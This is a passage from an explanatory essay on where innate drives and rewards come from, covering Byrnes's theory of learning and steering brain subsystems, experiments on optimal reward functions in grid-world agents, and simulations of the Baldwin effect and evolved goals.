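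Predictors also affect decisions. Byrnes believes the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, which together translate any thought, even a new one, into a list of quantities that innate circuits can use. A plan to fetch something from the basement may activate the spider concept, and the resulting prediction counts against the plan.

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge fits the idea that the brain predicts specific reactions separately. Rats learned that a squirt of disgustingly salty water came whenever a certain lever appeared, and they turned away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to induce a state of salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. If they had stored only a judgement that the lever was bad, they should have kept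 avoiding it. In Byrnes's explanation, one predictor signals that salt is coming, and the steering subsystem combines this with its own measure of the body's need for salt.

Unlike spiders, debt has no innate detector that responds to it even roughly. Byrnes treats wanting to get out of debt as a goal people build from innate drives and learned knowledge. A person might dread debt because it predicts hunger or other people's contempt. He also doubts that people have an innate fear of death. Children have to learn that death is permanent, and once they do, they can see that it would end everything else they want.

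### Social instincts

Friendship is harder to explain than either, because people react to what others feel, but their senses don't detect those feelings directly. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* offers a possible mechanism.

Innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking can each switch on a steering-subsystem signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). The thought of an absent person can also switch it on, through a short-term predictor.

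Other predictors learn from the person's own feelings. One takes its input from the cortex's model of how the body feels and learns the almost trivial rule that a feeling of pleasure goes with actual pleasure. Byrnes proposes that when the conspecific signal comes on, it disconnects this model from the person's own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the model settles into whatever feeling best fits the person's other thoughts, which are about someone else. The predictor then signals the other person's apparent pleasure or distress in the form it normally uses for the person's own.

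The steering subsystem can tell the two cases apart because the conspecific signal is on. It also has a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and a measure of how much is at stake. A simplified version of the proposed circuit is

reward = friendliness × importance × apparent pleasure

where friendliness runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and apparent pleasure is negative for distress. If a friend is delighted (+1) and the importance is 0.5, the reward is +0.5. If an enemy is miserable, the two minus signs cancel and the reward is again +0.5, so one circuit produces both compassion and spite.

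Byrnes thinks this circuit also explains the desire for social standing that puzzled Sutskever. The conspecific signal is especially strong when someone makes eye contact with the learner or says "hey", and at those moments that person is usually thinking about the learner. The circuit therefore responds most strongly when others are pleased or displeased with the learner. Rewarded in this way, the learner will come to want admiration, particularly from people who matter, although no part of the circuit represents admiration.

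The steering subsystem has signals for pleasure and fear but none for learned concepts such as saxophones. The proposal therefore predicts that social instincts respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think.

The existing experiments don't test this idea very well. Byrnes cites one in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and one in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them. But he points out that a happy rat might just squeak in a way that other rats find rewarding. He suggests finding the innate face detector and tracing its connections to see whether they lead to anything like the conspecific signal.

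Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less sure of the circuits for particular instincts. Marblestone admires the theory but calls it very speculative. He thinks academic neuroscientists have neglected such work partly because it's hard to say what the next experiment should be.

### How well the evidence supports the division

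Some of the account is ordinary neuroscience. Researchers have known for decades that signals from the eyes go to both the cortex and the superior colliculus, and that the amygdala learns to connect harmless cues with fear. In fruit flies, smell signals similarly go to both the mushroom body, which learns, and the lateral horn, whose responses are mostly innate. Within the mushroom body, dopamine signals train separate groups of neurons to predict things like food and harm. Byrnes's contribution is to generalise from such cases to nearly all human motivation.

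Counts of cell types give new support for the division itself. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases that sort the neurons of the whole mouse brain by which genes are active in them. The atlases show the greatest variety deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Different areas of the cortex mostly repeat the same types in slightly different proportions. Many researchers had expected the cortex to have the most types, and one well-known estimate gave it as many as 1,000.

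Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law:

number of types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵇ

In the learning regions b is below 1, so a region with twice as many neurons has fewer than twice as many types. In the steering regions b is above 1, so it has more than twice as many. A learning algorithm can grow by adding copies of the same parts, but a circuit that has to work without learning needs its neurons to connect to the right partners. Marblestone suggests that different molecular labels on the neurons guide these connections, which would make them different types.

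Byrnes's division would predict this, but so would other explanations. The brainstem and hypothalamus control breathing, swallowing, body temperature and many other unrelated functions, and might need many cell types for those alone. Chen and Macosko also adopt the terms "learning subsystem" and "steering subsystem" and the comparison with business software, so they didn't arrive at the same idea independently. The cell counts don't depend on their interpretation.

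Stimulating small groups of cells provides more specific evidence. In rodents, different groups in the steering regions can produce thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. Surgeons have caused despair, shame and, in one case, extreme generosity by stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus in human patients. These results suggest that the steering regions help produce social emotions as well as bodily feelings. They don't show how a learned concept comes to activate those cells, which is what the predictors are meant to explain.

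The boundary between the two subsystems is also not clear-cut. Chen and Macosko include the pallidum in the steering subsystem, while Byrnes names only the hypothalamus and brainstem. The thalamus is among the regions with the most varied cells, but it is on neither list. Steering circuits also change during life, with puberty, body fat and social rank altering the strength of innate drives. Chen and Macosko compare these changes to updating a setting in a program, and contrast them with the gradual adjustment of connections in the cortex.

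Innate structure also extends into the cortex. Miller points to genetic influences on its connections and on the insulation of its nerve fibres. Byrnes accepts that genes set the large-scale wiring and claims only that the fine connections start out random. He compares the cortex to a convolutional network, whose layers have a fixed arrangement but whose starting weights are random.

That reply doesn't cover every case. In chicks that had never seen a face, the neurons that responded to a face-like pattern were in a higher-order area of the forebrain, which belongs to the learning subsystem in Byrnes's division. They might have acquired the response from spontaneous activity before hatching, or from the signals of an innate detector lower in the brain. If genes built the response there directly, then at least one simple concept has a predictable location in the learning subsystem, and the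 second step of Turner's argument fails for that concept. That would not show that an abstract concept such as debt has a predictable location too.

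## Why the best reward can differ from the goal it serves

Evolution selects for having descendants, but none of the innate rewards in Byrnes's account is a reward for having them. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) offered a general explanation. A learner that gets its reward only from the final goal may pursue that goal less successfully than the same learner with a different reward.

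### The optimal reward formula

Take a learner whose way of learning is fixed, and a set of reward functions that someone could build into it. Choose one of them, put the learner in an environment drawn at random, and let it live there for a whole lifetime. Then score that lifetime by its fitness. After many such lifetimes, the average score measures how good the reward function is for this learner. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

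r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

R is the set of available reward functions, and "arg max" means the member of R that makes the quantity after it largest. The history h is the complete record of what the learner observed and did while using reward r. F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and over chance events within each one. The learner itself tries to increase only r.

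Suppose fitness is the number of meals eaten, and R includes a reward of 1 for each meal. If learners with this reward average 300 meals and learners with another reward in R average 400, the other reward is better. If no reward in R leads to an average above 300, the reward for meals is optimal. The optimal reward therefore leads to at least as much fitness as rewarding fitness directly, as long as R includes that reward.

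This guarantee follows from the definition and doesn't show that a better reward exists. It also covers only the average, so the optimal reward could still do worse in a particular environment. For animals, even the guarantee's condition is doubtful, because they have no sense organ that detects how many grandchildren they have.

### Practising before there is any food

To find out whether a better reward exists, Singh and colleagues built a 6-by-6 grid world divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the four corners hold a box, which gives six possible environments, and the boxes stay in place for the agent's whole life. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step because the food then escapes. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves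 the agent full for one step.

The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, b)]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. All estimates start close to zero.

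The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of where the agent was. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The table compares the best reward function with the best "fitness-based" one, which could use only two numbers, one for having just eaten and one for everything else.

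| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
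| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the longer life, an agent with the fitness-based reward gets −0.01 at every step of the first half, whatever it does. Every course of action is worth −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

The best reward is also negative while the agent is hungry, but it is −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening a box therefore raises the reward by 0.04. An agent that opens one every ten steps averages −0.046 per step, for a long-run value of about −4.6, compared with −5 for an agent that never opens any. This small difference is enough for the agent to learn where the boxes are and keep opening them. When the food arrives, it only has to learn to eat. It then eats at a nearly constant rate from the start, whereas the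 agent with the fitness-based reward starts slowly and speeds up as it learns what boxes are for.

The small penalty for ordinary hunger also encourages exploration. All estimates start near zero, so a steady penalty lowers the estimate for each action the agent has tried and makes untried actions look better. Singh and colleagues also tested fitness-based rewards that were zero on every step without a meal. Even the best of these did far worse, presumably because they didn't encourage exploration in this way.

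The agent ran back and forth between the boxes when given the best reward, but mostly waited beside one box when given the fitness-based reward. Using both boxes gets the agent more food, because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk to the other box is shorter than that. The researchers had set the chance of closing at 10 per cent per step to give this strategy an advantage.

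Food comes from boxes in all six environments, and the best reward reflects this. The boxes' location varies between environments, so the agent has to learn it. Singh and colleagues expect that, in general, the reward function can capture regularities that hold across the environments of many lifetimes, while the learned value function has to capture those that hold only within one lifetime. They also conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Sex is more closely connected with having descendants than childhood play is, but both only predict reproductive success.

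### When the reward for a useful step is too large

Some of the 54,000 reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open for more of the time than the best reward function did. These agents ate less because they didn't stop to eat after opening a box. This problem is similar to the one with Olds's lever, but milder. A large enough reward for a step towards the goal makes the learner pursue that step instead of the goal.

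A reward that differs from the goal can help only if its size falls within a narrow range. In another experiment on the same grid, from the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues, food is always available in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink its thirst has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward gave the hungry agent a lower reward when it was also thirsty. The best difference was 0.04 per step, and results quickly got worse when it was larger or smaller. When it was too large, the agent drank a lot and ate too little.

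A standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advises designers to use reward to tell a robot what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, think this is still good advice for someone choosing rewards by intuition. But their results show that a reward containing some of the "how" can do much better if its values are chosen well.

### A reward for doing something different

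The second experiment in the 2010 paper has a simpler world and a larger effect. Three dead-end corridors open off a shared column of squares, and a worm is at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when both are on the same square.

This agent learns a model of the world from experience and plans with it at every step, but the model's predictions depend only on the agent's current observation. The agent doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. After eating a worm, it expects that another may appear in the same place, which is the one place where the next worm never appears.

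The researchers considered rewards of the form

reward = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 for an action it took there one step ago, 0.5 for one it took two steps ago, and 0.95 for one it took 20 steps ago.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
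|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it usually got stuck. With the best reward, the agent earns about 0.94 for a move it hasn't made for 20 steps, more than six times what it earns for eating a worm. It still needs some reward for eating, since otherwise its only reason to eat would be that it hadn't done so lately.

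Unlike the rewards for learning progress described earlier, this reward never runs out. The agent could quickly learn the layout of the corridors and then have no more progress to make, but it would still have to keep checking them for worms.

### The gap comes from the learner's limits

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that a different reward helps because it compensates for something the learner can't do. Sorg and colleagues tested this by making the worm visible and varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan, from none to nine. From the worst position, the agent has to plan eight steps ahead to find a path to the worm. If it plans fewer steps, it sometimes sees no reward on any path and chooses at random. Rewarding it for moves it hasn't made recently makes it search systematically instead.

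With eight or more steps of planning, the agent did as well as possible when it was rewarded only for eating. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the best reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning would have. Agents of middling ability benefited most, so a more capable learner doesn't always gain less from a special reward.

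Sorg and colleagues repeated the task with the hidden worm in runs of 200,000 steps. The forgetful agent ate fewer than two worms on average when eating was its only reward, and about 14,900 with the best reward. That reward made up for much of the missing memory, but an agent that kept track of where the worm could be ate about 23,000.

Other limits on the agent call for other rewards. In a world called Dark Room, the agent can't tell apart two squares in the middle of its shortest route to the worm. Its model wrongly predicts that it can walk in on one side and come out on the other, so it keeps going in and coming back out on the same side. In another world, Windy, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and its model can't represent that the wind depends on where the worm is. The researchers allowed rewards for eating, for places where the model had been wrong, and for actions the agent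 had rarely tried. In both worlds, the best rewards strongly penalized places where the model had been wrong, which made the agent take a longer route around them.

| Reward | Worms per 10,000 steps, Dark Room | Worms per 10,000 steps, Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 138 | 335 |
| Best for Dark Room | 895 | 782 |
| Best for Windy | 896 | 806 |
| Rounded: 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error, 0.05 for rare actions | 896 | 801 |
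| Best possible while avoiding the difficult squares | 903 | 826 |

This is the opposite of a curiosity reward, because it penalises prediction error instead of rewarding it. An agent should seek out errors if it can learn from them, but avoid them if its model can never represent what happens in those situations. The measure of error also avoids penalising pure chance, because it averages errors with their signs. If the model expects heads half the time, its errors on coin flips are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. A wrong model keeps missing in the same direction, so its errors don't cancel out.

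The rounded reward did almost as well as the best one in each world, so the exact numbers mattered little here. For people who want to write rewards by hand, this is more encouraging than the narrow range for thirst, though two small worlds with the same agent are weak evidence.

### Too little time

When an agent has little time to learn, the best reward can even reverse the designer's preference. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

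| Steps available | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

In lives of medium length, the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to make up for the worms it missed while learning. Punishing it for eating fish keeps it from trying, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as highly as a worm. In longer lives, punishing it for eating worms stops it from eating its bait.

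Sorg compared these agents with ones that used the designer's values, plus whichever constant worked best when added to every reward. The comparison agents didn't benefit from fishing until their lives were about 40,000 steps long. The best reward also depended on how often the agent acted at random. The more random actions it took, the more often it ate the worm on the way to the fish, and the longer it had to live for fishing to be worthwhile.

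An agent without limits would gain nothing from any of these rewards. If it is rewarded for the goal itself, it already takes the actions with the highest expected score, including the right amount of exploration. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar argument about people in 2006. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about the number of their descendants. People lack that understanding, so it helps that they also want food and sex. Sorg cites their example of the fear of snakes, which often persists after someone has explained that a particular snake is harmless. People are not very good at telling snakes apart, and someone who mistakes a dangerous snake for a harmless one may die before they can learn from the mistake.

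Compensating for a permanent limit requires a permanent change of reward. Engineers more often add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Their effect wears off as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that such a reward would help with the boxes only if its effect lasted until the food arrived. It would not help the forgetful worm-eater for long, because that agent gets stuck by following the policy that is best according to its own model.

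### Finding the reward

The formula defines the best reward but gives no method for finding it. In the box experiments, Singh's team tried nearly every candidate on a list instead of simulating evolution. Testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 sampled environments each takes 10.8 million lifetimes, and the team repeated the tests with different learning rates and amounts of random action. The list covers seven situations, with fewer than five possible reward values for each on average. One more yes-or-no feature could double the number of situations, which would raise the number of candidates to about 2.9 billion if each situation had as many values.

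The researchers also did much of the work before the search began. They defined fitness, let the reward depend on the boxes to see whether play would emerge, and chose which values to try after experimenting with these environments. In the worm task, they included the term for actions not taken recently because they expected systematic exploration to help. The search then found how much weight each feature should have, which was still valuable, but it couldn't have discovered a feature that nobody had supplied.

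*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) searched for rewards with genetic programming, which keeps a population of small computer programs, tests them, and makes the next generation by altering and recombining the more successful ones. Each program computed a reward from the agent's situation. Its score was the number of steps on which agents learning from that reward in the world with food and water were not hungry. When the programs' only inputs were hunger and thirst, as in the original search, the evolved rewards did better than the best of the 3,240 rewards in that search, because the programs were not restricted to a fixed list of values.

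When Niekum also supplied the agent's position as an input, evolution fell behind at first but was ahead after about ten generations and ended with a slightly better reward. Adding two or four inputs of random numbers slowed it only a little. So selection could pick out the relevant features from a longer list, although a person still wrote the list and the fitness score. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, found that evolved rewards were only slightly better than the ordinary reward when the environment stayed the same, but the improvement was larger when the environment changed or when agents' lives were short. This fits Sorg's account, since an agent with plenty of time in a stable world can learn most of what it needs from the goal alone.

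Singh and colleagues write that the extensive search they used to find rewards supports an essential role for evolution in making animals' reinforcement learning useful. Their experiments support a role for search over many lifetimes. But the team found the rewards for opening boxes by systematically trying a list of candidates, which can't show that the search has to be evolution. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, improved rewards by following a gradient instead. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), rewards evolved through simulated births and deaths, which is closer to how evolution works in nature.

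## Simulated evolution of drives and of the ability to learn

In the searches for better rewards described so far, a person defined fitness and chose the reward's inputs. Other researchers have run simulations in which selection has to produce drives, behaviour or the ability to learn from random starting points. In most of these, the agents also learn during their lives, which changes what selection can achieve.

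The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning could steer evolution, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents have learned. Suppose some birds can learn to crack a new kind of nut. Those that learn fastest eat best and leave the most chicks, so genes that help with learning spread. If the nuts stay the same for long enough, selection will also favour genes that make the learning unnecessary, because practice takes time and beginners go hungry. After many generations the birds may crack nuts without practice. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

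### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the effect on a problem they chose to be extremely hard for selection alone. Each organism has 20 possible connections in its brain and benefits only if all 20 are correct, so an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible arrangements.

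Each connection has its own gene, which can be correct, incorrect or undecided. An undecided gene leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life. The organism sets all its switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if every connection is correct. An organism with even one incorrect gene can never succeed.

The population had 1,000 organisms. At the start, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter incorrect and half undecided. An organism that succeeded on guess number g had a fitness of

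fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1,000)

An organism born with all 20 connections right scored 20, and one that never succeeded scored 1. Fitter organisms mated more often. Each child took the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other, and inherited none of the switch settings its parents had found.

The formula implies the following averages for organisms whose other genes are all correct.

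| Undecided genes | Chance of success per guess | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | no guess needed | 20 |

With learning, fitness rises gradually towards the complete set of right genes, instead of jumping only when the set is complete. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the model, learning makes a partial set of the right genes valuable when it would otherwise be useless. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms would have no incorrect gene, but their descendants can spread because some of them succeed.

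In the simulation, incorrect genes became rare well before the fiftieth generation, but undecided genes stayed common. This is because going from one undecided gene to none adds only 0.04 to fitness, as the table shows, so selection barely favors it. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the same problem.

### How much the learning helped

The disappearance of incorrect genes is only the first half of the Baldwin effect. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) point out that the original simulation showed selection favouring learning, which is not very surprising, but did not show the learned behaviour becoming innate. In one of their runs with the same settings, every organism had the undecided form of one gene by generation 91. The model has no mutation, so a fully innate solution was impossible from then on.

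They therefore ran the model many times, ending each run when all the organisms were identical or the innate solution had become impossible. The innate solution took over in about 17 per cent of runs. They estimated that without learning the chance would be about 9 in 100 million.

That huge difference depends on the comparison. Without learning, an undecided gene is as bad as an incorrect one, so the population starts with three-quarters of its genes wrong. In *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015) had earlier tried a population with half its genes correct, half incorrect and none undecided. With 1,000 organisms and no learning, the correct combination took over in 14 of 100 runs, in under 150 generations. A larger set of simulations gave a 17.2 per cent chance of success, practically the same as with learning.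 With about 10,000 organisms, success was almost certain.

Santos and colleagues calculated that a good combination spreads despite mating, contrary to Hinton and Nowlan's argument that mating would break it up first. A perfect organism mates 20 times as often as an ordinary one, and about one in 19 of its children with a random partner is also perfect. It therefore leaves 20/19 perfect children on average, slightly more than one.

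So learning improved the odds by a factor of almost two million compared with one population without learning, and not at all compared with another. The second comparison seems to me a fairer test of whether learning is necessary, because an organism that can't learn must still either have each connection or lack it. The first is relevant if correct genes are rare at the start. Fontanari and Santos calculate that the advantage would have been far larger if only a tenth of the genes had been correct, and that learning would have reduced the odds if undecided genes had been rare.

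Making learning too easy can also make the innate solution less likely to take over. Its chances were highest when each organism had around 250 guesses, not 1,000. With many guesses, organisms that still have a few undecided genes do nearly as well as perfect ones, so selection only weakly favors replacing those genes with correct fixed ones.

It is uncertain how often this happens in nature. Santos and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the Baldwin effect still lacked convincing empirical support after more than a century. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that the effect is of little interest if fitness in natural problems already rises gradually enough for selection to find good solutions without help from learning.

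### Inheriting goals as well as behaviour

The organisms in this model recognise the correct neural network as soon as they have it. Hinton and Nowlan mention in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can start. They built it into the model, but an animal must inherit some way to tell whether it is doing well.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, also left this to selection. Each of their agents has two neural networks. The action network chooses moves, starting with inherited weights that change as the agent learns. The evaluation network rates how good the agent's situation is with a single number. Its weights are also inherited but stay fixed for life, so it acts as a set of innate goals.

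Learning depends on the change in that number from one step to the next:

learning signal = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

If an agent moves towards a plant and its evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the learning signal is +0.2, and the agent becomes more likely to make the same move in similar circumstances. An agent that has inherited an evaluation network that rates predators highly will learn just as efficiently to approach them. It will then probably be eaten, and its evaluation network will be lost. Agents have children if they gather enough energy, and die if they starve or suffer too much damage, but nobody tells them which goals are good.

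Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one. They then ran one successful population for far longer. Its early agents had to learn that plants were worth approaching, but later agents tended to approach them from birth, as Baldwin would have predicted.

The population eventually died out, which Ackley and Littman linked to an effect they called shielding. Once agents behave well from birth, a bad evaluation network does less harm, so selection no longer removes it. Innate behaviour can therefore protect bad goals from selection, and if the behaviour ever needs to change, agents will learn the wrong thing from those goals.

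### A repeat with thousands of trials

The original paper gave no measures of uncertainty and left out many settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world as a 100-by-100 grid with plants, predators, walls, and trees where agents can hide. They ran 4,000 trials of each strategy, and each trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

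They also tried replacing the networks with lists of two rules, each with a condition and a set of preferred moves. The second rule matters only to the extent that the first doesn't apply. Learning adjusts the conditions and preferences gradually, much as it adjusts the weights of a network. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out, counting populations still alive at the limit as 2,000.

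| Strategy | Networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | not tested |

Agents that walked at random lasted 864 steps. Evolution and learning together did best in both columns, in line with the original result. But here the programmers' choice of a good structure helped more than evolution did. Switching from networks to rule lists gained about 200 steps, while adding evolution to a learning network gained only about 60. Rule lists that learned without evolution outlasted networks that had both.

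Networks that evolved without learning did worse than random walkers, possibly because the trials were so short. In the original work, the Baldwin effect and shielding appeared in runs of more than three million steps, 1,500 times as long as these trials. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo limited the length because of their hardware. The limit gives selection very little time to remove bad mutations, let alone build good goals. It also makes the advantage of the best strategy, rule lists that both evolve and learn, look smaller than it is, since 23 per cent of the populations with such lists were still alive when their trials stopped.

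The learning-only result is hard to interpret for another reason. These agents inherit nothing but need an evaluation network to learn from, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't specify how they set its weights. If the weights were random, the agents were learning to pursue arbitrary goals, and it is odd that this helped them outlive non-learning networks by about 110 steps. If the weights came from somewhere else, the agents had innate goals after all. Either way, the result doesn't show that learning works well without innate goals.

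### When accurate goals evolve

Ackley and Littman made it fairly easy for goals to evolve by giving the evaluation network the agent's own health and energy as inputs. An agent with a built-in energy gauge only needs to evolve a preference for high readings. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, gave their agents no such gauge. They also argue that at least one of an agent's standards for judging its actions must be innate, but their experiments test when selection can produce a good one.

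They built three tiny worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. The agent sees only the number of its current state, written as four binary digits. Each state adds −1, 0 or +1 to the agent's fitness, but the agent never observes these values.

- In the first world, each action flips one of the four digits. States with two 1s are good, those with three or four are bad, and the rest are neutral.
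- In the second, the actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, wrapping round after 15. Every third state is good, every third is neutral and every third is bad.
- In the third, each action moves the agent forward by one, two or three states, but which action moves it how far depends on where it is. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 are good, and states 1, 5, 9 and 13 are bad.

Each population had 60 agents. Some had an action network that couldn't learn. Others had an action network and an inherited evaluation network much like Ackley and Littman's. These agents visited every state 500 times, and their fitness was their average over all visits, including the early ones, when they were still learning. The results after 200 generations, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

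| World | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Learning clearly helped only in the third world, where the evolved goals were also the most accurate. With 100 visits to each state, the correlation between an agent's evaluation of states and their real fitness rose to just over 0.7 there, compared with about 0.25 in the first world and 0.4 in the second.

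Batali and Grundy explain this by splitting the agent's problem into knowing which states are good and knowing where its actions lead. In the third world each part is fairly simple, but working out the best action from both together is harder. Evolution can therefore supply the goals while learning discovers how to reach them. In the first world the best action is easy to evolve directly (roughly, add a 1 if there are few and remove one if there are many), so learning mostly wastes time. In the second world both parts are difficult, and splitting the problem doesn't help much.

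This is some of the clearest evidence in these simulations that innate drives are useful when it is simpler to specify what is good than how to achieve it. The taste for sugar is a natural example, since there are many ways of finding sugar. But three worlds are a small sample, and another design of agent gained nothing from learning even in the third.

The third world also produced the Baldwin effect. In one long run, agents in generation 400 performed better at birth than agents in generation 20 did after visiting every state 100 times. Batali and Grundy then gave every newborn random starting weights in the network that learns, so that only its goals could evolve. Fitness fell a lot. In one design, though, the evolved goals became more accurate than before, the reverse of shielding, because those agents couldn't be born with good habits and so depended on good goals.

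### Goals that are wrong in useful ways

Even in the third world, the evolved goals did not match fitness exactly. One agent that Batali and Grundy examined gave high ratings to the four good states, but also to states 2, 10 and 14, which are neutral.

These errors helped the agent avoid a bad state. From state 12, two actions lead to state 13, which is bad, and the other two lead to states 14 and 15, which are neutral. The agent's learning rule treats an evaluation above 0.5 as success and anything lower as failure. If the agent rated both neutral states as failures, the rule would discourage every action from state 12 equally. Because the agent overrates state 14, it learns to go there and avoids state 13.

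A second kind of agent, whose learning rule uses the full range of evaluations, evolved nearly the same ratings. Batali and Grundy suggest that the overrated states help this agent in another way, by attracting it so that it spends its time among fewer states and learns more about each.

A third kind of agent learned to predict which state each action would lead to, and then chose the action whose predicted result it rated highest. Its predictions were badly wrong, although it trained on the true results. The agent was born with a strong tendency to predict that the first of the state's four binary digits would be 1. This merged states 0 and 8, 1 and 9, and so on, leaving eight states to learn about instead of 16. The two states in each pair had the same fitness, so confusing them did the agent no harm.

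Over the generations, such agents became fitter but predicted less accurately. Batali and Grundy trace this to the early generations, when the agents' goals were nearly random. Accurate predictions don't help an agent with the wrong goals, so selection kept whichever prediction errors happened to compensate for errors in the goals. Later goals evolved to suit the distorted predictions. A designer who put one of these evolved goals in an agent with an accurate model could easily make that agent worse.

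In the earlier experiments on optimal rewards, researchers deliberately searched for rewards that differed from fitness. In these simulations, the same kind of difference evolved without a deliberate search. Selection acts on what agents do, not directly on whether their goals or beliefs are accurate.

### Drives for food and movement

Unlike these agents, which could all inherit some of their behaviour, the newborns in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* inherit only what they find rewarding and have to learn how to behave. The agents are discs that move around a flat world by pushing with their left and right sides. They gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and staying alive. Nobody ranks the agents or chooses the parents, but well-fed agents are more likely to have a child, and hungry or old ones are more likely to die.

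An agent's reward at each step is

reward = a × food eaten + 0.01 × b × effort of moving

A child inherits a and b from its single parent with small random changes. Both start near zero. The simulation ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

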